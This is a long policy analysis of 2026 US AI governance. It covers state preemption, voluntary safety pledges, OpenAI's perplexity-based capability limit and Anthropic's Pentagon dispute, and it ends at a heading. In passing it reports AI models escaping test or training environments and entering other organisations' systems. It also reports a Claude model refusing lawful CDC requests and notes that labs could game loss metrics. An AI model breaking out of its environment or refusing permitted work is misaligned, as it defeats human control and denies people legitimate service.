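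Nvidia and Meta object to separate state rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would halt the industry and that one federal standard would be wiser. California's SB 53 took effect the next month without halting the industry. Meta has funded campaign groups that oppose state AI laws.

SpaceX's position has changed the most. In August 2024 Elon Musk said California should probably pass SB 1047, a safety bill that most of the industry opposed. His AI company, xAI, has since sued two states over milder laws.

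The companies mostly agree on copyright. OpenAI, Google and Meta all told the White House in 2025 that American law should let developers train models on copyrighted material. Preemption is barely an issue here because copyright law is already federal. The state law that comes closest to the subject is California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. It is one of the laws xAI is challenging in court.

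AI companies are less united on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta argued in 2025 that the United States needs open models to beat China, but Mark Zuckerberg wrote that July that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, publishes its own. Microsoft releases the weights of its small Phi models, and xAI has released those of older Grok models. Open weights complicate any power to reverse a release, since a government can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

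On liability, Google told the White House that developers often cannot see how their customers use a model, and that customers are usually better placed to manage the risks of a particular use. Microsoft has accepted one kind of liability by contract. Since 2023 it has promised to defend business customers if copyright owners sue them over the output of its Copilot products.

### The European code

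The European Union's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the act.

OpenAI says it was the first US company to sign the code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral also signed the whole code, though Google complained that it could slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright chapter overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Nvidia and the Chinese developers were not on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

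Meta must still comply with the act after refusing to sign the code, but it has to prove its compliance some other way and can expect more questions from the regulator. The other companies' signatures, however, weaken one complaint about American state laws. CSIS found that the European regime covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any of those laws. A company that follows the whole code is therefore already doing much of the work that California asks for.

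### xAI against Colorado

President Trump demanded a single federal standard in November 2025 and signed an executive order a month later. The order could not cancel state laws, so it told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The Justice Department set up a task force in January to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws by March, a first step towards withholding broadband money from those states. It still hadn't done so in June, according to Jung's commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation.

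The task force's first case was a lawsuit xAI had already filed against a 2024 Colorado law. The law, due to take effect on 30 June 2026, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. xAI sued on 9 April. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company claimed that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. None of these is a preemption claim, because there was no federal AI statute for the Colorado law to conflict with.

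The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later. It argued that the law violated equal protection, because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcome by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The same day, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court approved the pause three days later.

Jung counts this as the task force's first win, and in practice it was, though the court never ruled on whether the law was constitutional. Both sides had asked for the pause, HR Dive reports, and xAI kept the right to renew its challenge within 28 days of new rules or a new law. Colorado's legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 9 May, according to AlgeriaTech. The bill drops the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint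 xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). In June, Jung expected the governor to sign it.

xAI thus got most of what it wanted without setting a precedent that would help it elsewhere. Its California case may matter more for frontier models. A judge there refused to suspend AB 2013 and xAI appealed. If the appeal court decides that forcing a company to describe its training data violates free speech, lawyers will try the same argument against SB 53, which forces companies to publish their safety frameworks.

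### The argument for uniform or fewer rules

The companies argue both for the same rules everywhere and for lighter rules. These demands are often made together, but an argument for one may not support the other.

Lehane says that uncoordinated state laws would be hard for regulators to enforce and confusing for consumers. The sponsors quoted in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) also warn of a "patchwork". But laws can differ without conflicting. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a developer that reports within 72 hours obeys both. CSIS found that the frontier laws and bills it compared share four core duties: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. They differ mainly in scope and definitions, which makes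 more work for lawyers but rarely forces a company to break one law to obey another.

A better version of the complaint is that if companies follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, that state's legislature is writing rules for people who cannot vote for its members. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told a House subcommittee in 2025 that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could deny all Americans the benefits of AI. A single federal law would solve this problem equally well whether it was strict or lenient, so this is an argument only for uniformity.

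The next claim is that compliance falls hardest on small firms. Lehane writes that a patchwork of state laws would divert the resources of start-ups in particular. The general point is sound, because legal costs don't shrink with the size of the firm. But it is a poor argument against the three frontier laws, because their heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. Even 20 compliance staff at $500,000 each would cost a developer of that size only 2 percent of its revenue.

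Few of the costs have been measured, and the best-known figures are forecasts about other laws. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated in 2022 that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, it would cost the economy more than $1 trillion over ten years. In 2021 the European Commission expected its AI Act to add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 percent, to the cost of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. A supporting study estimated that setting up a quality-management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, which could put a start-up out of business but would be a minor expense for a large company.

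Those European figures concern AI in areas such as hiring and credit, which Colorado's original law also covered. The small-firm argument is therefore a serious one against laws of that kind. But OpenAI's clause would leave most of them in place, as would the June draft from the House, which exempted state rules on the use of AI. The proposed preemption would mainly relieve the largest developers, and helping start-ups would take a different law.

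Competition with China is an argument for fewer rules. Frazier told the House that America's lead was uncertain while its adversaries directed their laws and resources towards technology. This argument supports preemption only if state laws slow American developers by an amount that matters, and so far there is little evidence that they do. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect. The most far-reaching intervention by any American government in a frontier model that year was the federal order in June that led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. China also regulates AI companies. Since 2023 it has required them to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before they offer many generative AI services to the public. These examples don't prove that state laws never slow developers, and stricter laws, such as a power to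 block releases, could slow them much more.

Colorado is good evidence for the last claim, that legislators are writing rules too early. The state passed a broad law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before any company had to comply. CSIS notes a similar retreat in that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the "kill switch" from SB 1047, a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

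But if nobody yet knows which rules work, that is also an argument against a federal maximum, because a single national rule would spread any mistake to every state and remove the comparison that would reveal it. Congress is also slow to revise its laws. The Carnegie Endowment reports that opponents of preemption value experimentation over uniformity for this reason, and LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, recommends dividing authority between Washington and the states step by step over several years. The three-year limit in the June draft was a sensible concession to this problem, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposes an expiry date for preemption.

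### Congress in December 2026

No federal law yet overrides the state frontier laws. In March, the White House asked Congress to preempt certain state AI laws as part of a package that also covers child protection, intellectual property and free speech, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that the Senate talks had stalled and that the negotiators might not even introduce a bill before the election.

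Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new majority could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The party is divided over preemption. Trahan sponsored a bill that includes it, and Amy Klobuchar negotiated over a draft that did, but Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, has denounced "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. President Trump can veto a bill that leaves state laws in place, so the most likely bargain is stricter federal duties in exchange for some preemption. OpenAI has said it would accept that deal, while Anthropic's answer would depend on how strict the duties were.

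## Voluntary commitments and proposed limits on capability

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so federal policy on their safety depends largely on voluntary commitments. These are promises companies make about their own conduct, which no law requires and which they can withdraw. Six AI companies made a set of these commitments at the White House in September 2026. In November OpenAI proposed a more ambitious one, under which rival developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability.

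### Pledges, contracts and laws

Suppose a company says an outside auditor will check its models every year, but then doesn't hire one. If a law requires the audit, a regulator can punish the company whether or not it made a promise. Illinois will be able to do this from 2028. If the promise is in a contract with a customer, that customer can sue, but usually nobody else can.

US consumer-protection law also applies to some public promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads customers about something likely to affect their decisions, such as whether anyone has audited the product. The FTC would find it easier to prove that a company lied about a past audit than that it never meant to arrange a future one. A first offence tends to end in an order to stop rather than a fine. If a company made a promise only to the White House and never used it to sell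 anything, breaking it would probably bring no more than embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

### The voluntary review of new models

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models for 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Early access gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. The order also directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks for AI models, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

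The order binds only agencies, so a developer that refuses the 30 days breaks no rule. But ten days after Trump signed it, his administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. A developer deciding whether to cooperate has to consider what else the government could do, which makes the review less voluntary in practice than it is under the order.

The administration completed its framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. In September a coalition of groups asked for its release. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. Without published criteria, outsiders also cannot tell whether officials treat a company they dislike the same way as one they favour.

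### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Microsoft did not. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for SpaceX's xAI.

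The accord has four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and make sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent auditor should then assess the controls itself. A committee of independent directors should oversee the work and receive reports from the team and the auditor.

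Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already had several of these practices. These practices had not prevented a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from a test environment, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some after meeting the administration's AI task force, and the White House announced them on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board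 committee meeting.

These dates make the accord easier to check, and companies would have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. The dates also apply to Meta and Nvidia, which have objected to state rules. But auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on December 31, meet the accord's deadline, and still have no findings to show a year later.

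The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is international but looser. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France and Canada signed, but the United States and China did not. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House document, while Google and Meta signed only the White House document and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. The missing signatures matter most for the incident alerts, since a warning system works badly without two of the largest developers and the two leading AI powers.

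### OpenAI's proposed limit

Neither document restricts how capable a model may be. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November, proposes that developers agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

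The essay leaves out most of what would make this a rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the essay does not give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a consequence for a breach. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair about the essay, which gives no number, but too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves can still bind until somebody meets the condition for moving it. Altman and Brockman were more definite about enforcement in 2023. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which they wrote with Ilya Sutskever, called for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems.

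OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had offered more detail a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which proposes comparing developers' progress based on a measure called perplexity. Developers would promise not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

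### How perplexity works

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen.

If a model gives the correct tokens in a two-token passage probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the probability of the whole passage is 0.5 × 0.125, or 0.0625. Giving each token 0.25 would produce the same result. Perplexity is 1 divided by 0.25, which is 4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens 0.8 and 0.45, which is equivalent to 0.6 each, for a perplexity of about 1.7.

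Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, which seems a small change for such a large difference in ability. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2), but says he does not know what they will be.

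A limit in that range would soon matter. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.7 would take nearly three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one. The acceleration may not be entirely real. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

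### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. This can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 scores 137 and o3 scores 149, even though GPT-4.5 has the lower loss, which should indicate a stronger model. A limit on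 loss alone would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker of the two, before o3.

Kaplan's second point is that a developer can manipulate the measure. A low loss indicates a strong model, so a company near the limit would want its loss to look higher. Kaplan says it can do this without weakening the model. According to oaoage, changing how the company organises training or formats the test can be enough.

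Even if companies reported honestly, their loss figures would not be comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in eight. The predictions are equally good, but the loss is about 1.04 per token if the word is split into two tokens and about 0.69 if it is split into three, which is already inside Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to a fixed limit because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Measuring loss per character on shared test text would solve this part of the problem.

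The last drawback Kaplan raises is that if the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, shares this worry and says that more reinforcement learning reliably makes models less aligned with what people want.

Loss is still of some use despite these objections. Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", so Kaplan's first and third points are arguments about what those should be. Kaplan wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also considers loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute, which the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act use to decide which models they cover. Using several measures would make the limit harder to game, but it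 would also give the companies more to argue about when one of them appeared to have exceeded it.

### When a voluntary limit holds

In this example, two companies, A and B, have each promised to stay below a limit. The table lists invented payoffs, with A's first, and higher numbers are better for the company.

| What the companies do | Without verification | With verification and a penalty |
|---|---|---|
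| Both keep to the limit | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A keeps to it, B exceeds it | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| A exceeds it, B keeps to it | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both exceed it | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |

Without verification, A gains a point by exceeding the limit, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps its promise, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it. B faces the same choice, so both exceed the limit and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3.

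The last column adds an inspector with a 50% chance of catching a breach and a penalty of 4 points. The average penalty for exceeding the limit is then 2 points, and each company does better by keeping its promise whatever the other does. If the penalty were only 1 point, the average would be half a point, less than the 1 point gained from a breach, and both companies would go back to exceeding the limit despite the inspector. The auditors that companies hire under the White House accord can at best provide the inspection, since the accord has no penalty except a damaged reputation.

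A company that fears its own technology may have different payoffs. In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. Altman and Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". If A thought that exceeding the limit alone was worth only 2 points, because it might lose control of the model, it would keep its promise as long as it trusted B to do the same. An inspector could then help just by showing each company that the other had kept its word. But this pause, like OpenAI's earlier ones, came after an accident, and companies would have to keep to a limit before any accident happened.

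Developers are only beginning to accept inspection of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. According to Newton's *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026), OpenAI has said it will do the same. Convincing people who can't see the evidence is still hard, as an earlier assessment showed. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them, to avoid helping competitors. Checking a limit might be easier, because an inspector could report only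 whether a company had crossed it, though rivals would still have to trust the inspector.

The table also covers only two companies. If one large developer stayed out, the others could feel they were accepting the zero in the table. Newton argues that restrictions on capability would need enforcement powers that do not yet exist, and that no single company or country could impose such restrictions.

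### Antitrust law

An agreement between competitors to limit capability could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact not to build a better model closely resembles an agreement not to compete. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids led to unsafe work. Courts are usually more tolerant of shared technical standards, so joint work on tests and audits carries less legal risk than a ceiling on capability.

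Kaplan says laboratories could adopt Pachocki's proposal individually. A company that restrains only itself has made no agreement with its rivals. But a common limit is meant to get rivals to act together, and a court could treat a series of matching announcements as evidence of an agreement.

Newton suggests a waiver that would explicitly let AI companies cooperate on safety, but acknowledges the fear that it would help the leading companies consolidate their power. There is some precedent for this fear, as in 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay the equipment. Congress could limit a waiver to safety tests and capability limits, with no protection for deals on prices or customers. It could also set the capability limit by law, so that a company that stopped there would be obeying a statute rather than making a pact.

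### Whether pledges delay law

Critics of voluntary commitments worry that they give politicians a reason to do nothing. Trump gave these critics some support when he told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures, and reports that David Sacks treated the job as done. Senate talks had stalled by the same week, but the senators were already divided, so the accord probably did not cause the delay.

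A pledge can still become the basis for a law. The accord mentions later laws or regulations, Amodei called it only "a start", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force. California offers a good precedent. Anthropic adopted a voluntary safety policy in 2023, most of its leading rivals copied it in some form, and in 2025 SB 53 required large developers to publish such frameworks and follow them.

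A pledge can also shape the law that replaces it. Under SB 53, each developer still writes its own framework, much as it did when the practice was voluntary. If Congress copied the White House accord into a statute, companies would have to hire auditors, but those auditors would report to the companies' own boards. Legislators would still have to decide who else sees the findings and what happens to a company that fails an audit.

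## Serving the state and refusing it

Several companies that signed the White House accord also sell AI to the American military, so the government is their customer as well as their overseer. State alignment is the degree to which a company adopts a government's strategic aims and serves them. (AI researchers use "alignment" for something else, making AI systems follow human intentions.)

An ordinary supplier has little state alignment. It sells a ministry the same chatbot it sells a bank, on much the same terms. A strategic partner builds products for the state's purposes and accepts some of the government's aims, perhaps by turning away customers in a rival country, but it can still refuse. A company that cannot refuse is an instrument of the state, whatever its managers think.

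A company can obey the law without any of this. Anthropic did so in June 2026, when it switched off two models on the government's orders and publicly objected the same day. State ownership is also a separate matter. Norway's government owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor but lets it operate commercially, while a Chinese developer with only private shareholders may find it very hard to refuse a request from the Chinese government.

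### The case for leadership by democracies

Anthropic says openly that it wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Amodei claims that AI will become the main source of any nation's military and economic strength. In his view, a state with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses in a data centre could, for example, put 10 million to work on strategy and another 10 million on weapons research. He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

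This is a forecast, and a technological lead does not always bring so much power. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union took control of much of Eastern Europe in those years.

The next premise is that this power is safer with some governments than with others. Soldiers may refuse an unlawful order, but an automated drone army might obey it, so a government with powerful AI could entrench itself permanently. Anthropic argues that governments that answer to their people face checks on how they use technology. Amodei concludes that democracies should lead and should form a coalition to keep their lead.

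Members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety rules, defend one another with AI, and reject AI-powered repression at home. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Less democratic countries could join once they met the standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

If China believes that being three years behind would be like fighting marines when armed only with swords, it has a strong reason to race because it cannot safely accept second place. Both sides will then be tempted to cut safety testing. Defenders of the coalition can reply that China is racing anyway, and that only a country with a comfortable lead can risk slowing down. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader does slow down at some point, and Amodei does not say when that would be.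 The offer of membership may not slow the race either, because the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up AI-powered repression to join, and it may see that as giving up part of its hold on power.

The argument also depends on democracies staying democratic. Amodei writes that AI cannot safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and to stop agencies from buying bulk personal data for surveillance. He also suggests giving a court or legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons. Coalition members would need similar safeguards. The United States, which would lead the coalition, has not adopted these safeguards and so does not yet meet the coalition's entry standard.

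Allies, by contrast, worry that the leading country could cut them off. The June order covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, even though Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists Britain's AI Security Institute among those that had helped test the model's safeguards. Under Amodei's plan, members would share chips freely, but no rule would stop the leading country from withdrawing access to models.

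### Chip sales to China

Export controls are the part of the plan that already exists. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. The controls can work because the supply chain depends on so few companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of these chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Amodei credits the controls with much of America's lead and calls two pending bills to tighten them, MATCH and OVERWATCH, "a good first step". Anthropic also wants protection against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

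Nvidia disagrees, and Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in 2025. He argues that they cost American companies sales and push China to develop its own chips, and that the United States is better off if developers everywhere build on American hardware. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this view, as Anthropic has in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors.

The Trump administration moved towards Nvidia's position in December 2025, when it agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Huang is probably right that the controls encourage Chinese chipmakers. But selling chips may not keep China dependent for long, because Beijing has been pressing its companies to switch to domestic chips anyway. Meanwhile, Chinese developers can use the chips they buy to train models.

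### How the other companies line up

OpenAI uses much of the same language as Anthropic but has been looser about its partners. It has promoted "democratic AI" since 2025, yet the first partner in its programme to build data centres abroad was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies. (Anthropic has taken investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, so its own line is not strict either.)

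In 2018, after employees protested against its work on military drones, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, when it too said that democracies should lead in AI. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform.

Meta banned military uses of its Llama models until November 2024, when it made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. The ban was hard to enforce because anyone could download the models. Researchers linked to the Chinese army had already adapted an early version.

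Microsoft has sold to the American military for decades, but in September 2025 it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft was enforcing much the same limit on surveillance that the Pentagon would not accept from Anthropic.

France's Mistral offers European governments a way to avoid depending on American suppliers. It signed an agreement with the French armed forces ministry, announced in January 2026, to supply models that run on French-controlled computers. That makes it a strategic partner of France, and it becomes more attractive to European governments each time Washington restricts an American model.

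Chinese developers have much less room to refuse. A 2017 law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and rules from 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The state also tries to influence business decisions, not always successfully. The press reported in 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia's when the training failed.

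### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was already a strategic partner of the American military when their dispute began. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for some purposes it restricted for other customers, including offensive cyber operations.

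In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. It kept its ban on lethal autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude was reliable enough, and its ban on mass surveillance of Americans because it thought existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

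In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and said that if it refused he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the court order, noted that the two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

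Amodei replied on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. But on 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo had called Anthropic a "hostile party", emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

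Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence in court did not support this. Anthropic cannot enter, alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has deployed, or see what soldiers ask it. Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract.

The government had better evidence on other points. Michael said that in December Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so a model can obstruct lawful work without anyone at the company intervening. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the Pentagon tests each model before using it, but no test can cover every situation that may arise in a war.

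### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that a challenge to one designation went to a district court in California, while a challenge to the other had to go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Government action | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under the Pentagon's own supply-chain law (section 3252) | District court, San Francisco | Struck down on 27 August |
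| Trump's ban on use by any federal agency | District court, San Francisco | Blocked on 27 August |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | District court, San Francisco | Blocked on 27 August |
| Designation under the government-wide supply-chain law (section 4713) | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld on 25 September |

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also held that the designation broke the statute, which is about the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system, but added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

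The appeals court ruled two to one for the government. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

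Both rulings can stand because they concern different designations. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court this after losing in California. The definitions also differ, since section 4713 covers sabotage by "any person", not only by an adversary. But the courts disagree about whether the government was retaliating against Anthropic for its views, a question common to both cases. Lin relied heavily on what officials had said and done at the time. By refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case continued, the appeals court had shown that it would give more weight to military judgement. It weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United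 States Department of War*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but under Lin's ruling civilian agencies can use Claude and defence contractors can do other business with Anthropic.

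### The same uses in rivals' agreements

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and to AI directing autonomous weapons, but its contract lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. To guard against those uses, the contract relies on existing law, on running the models only in the cloud, and on OpenAI staff with security clearances. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause in March that forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

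The weapons clause in OpenAI's deal is weaker than the limit Anthropic wanted, which would have applied even to lawful uses. OpenAI's clause bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. In an internal memo quoted in the court order, Amodei called the deal's protections "safety theater". This goes too far, because cloud-only deployment gives OpenAI some ability to notice misuse, which Anthropic lacks for the models it hands over.

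xAI accepted the "any lawful use" standard for classified systems in February. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Some of their employees had, however. The Clearinghouse's docket lists a brief for Anthropic from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity, and others from technology trade associations and retired senior officers.

### The suspension of June 2026

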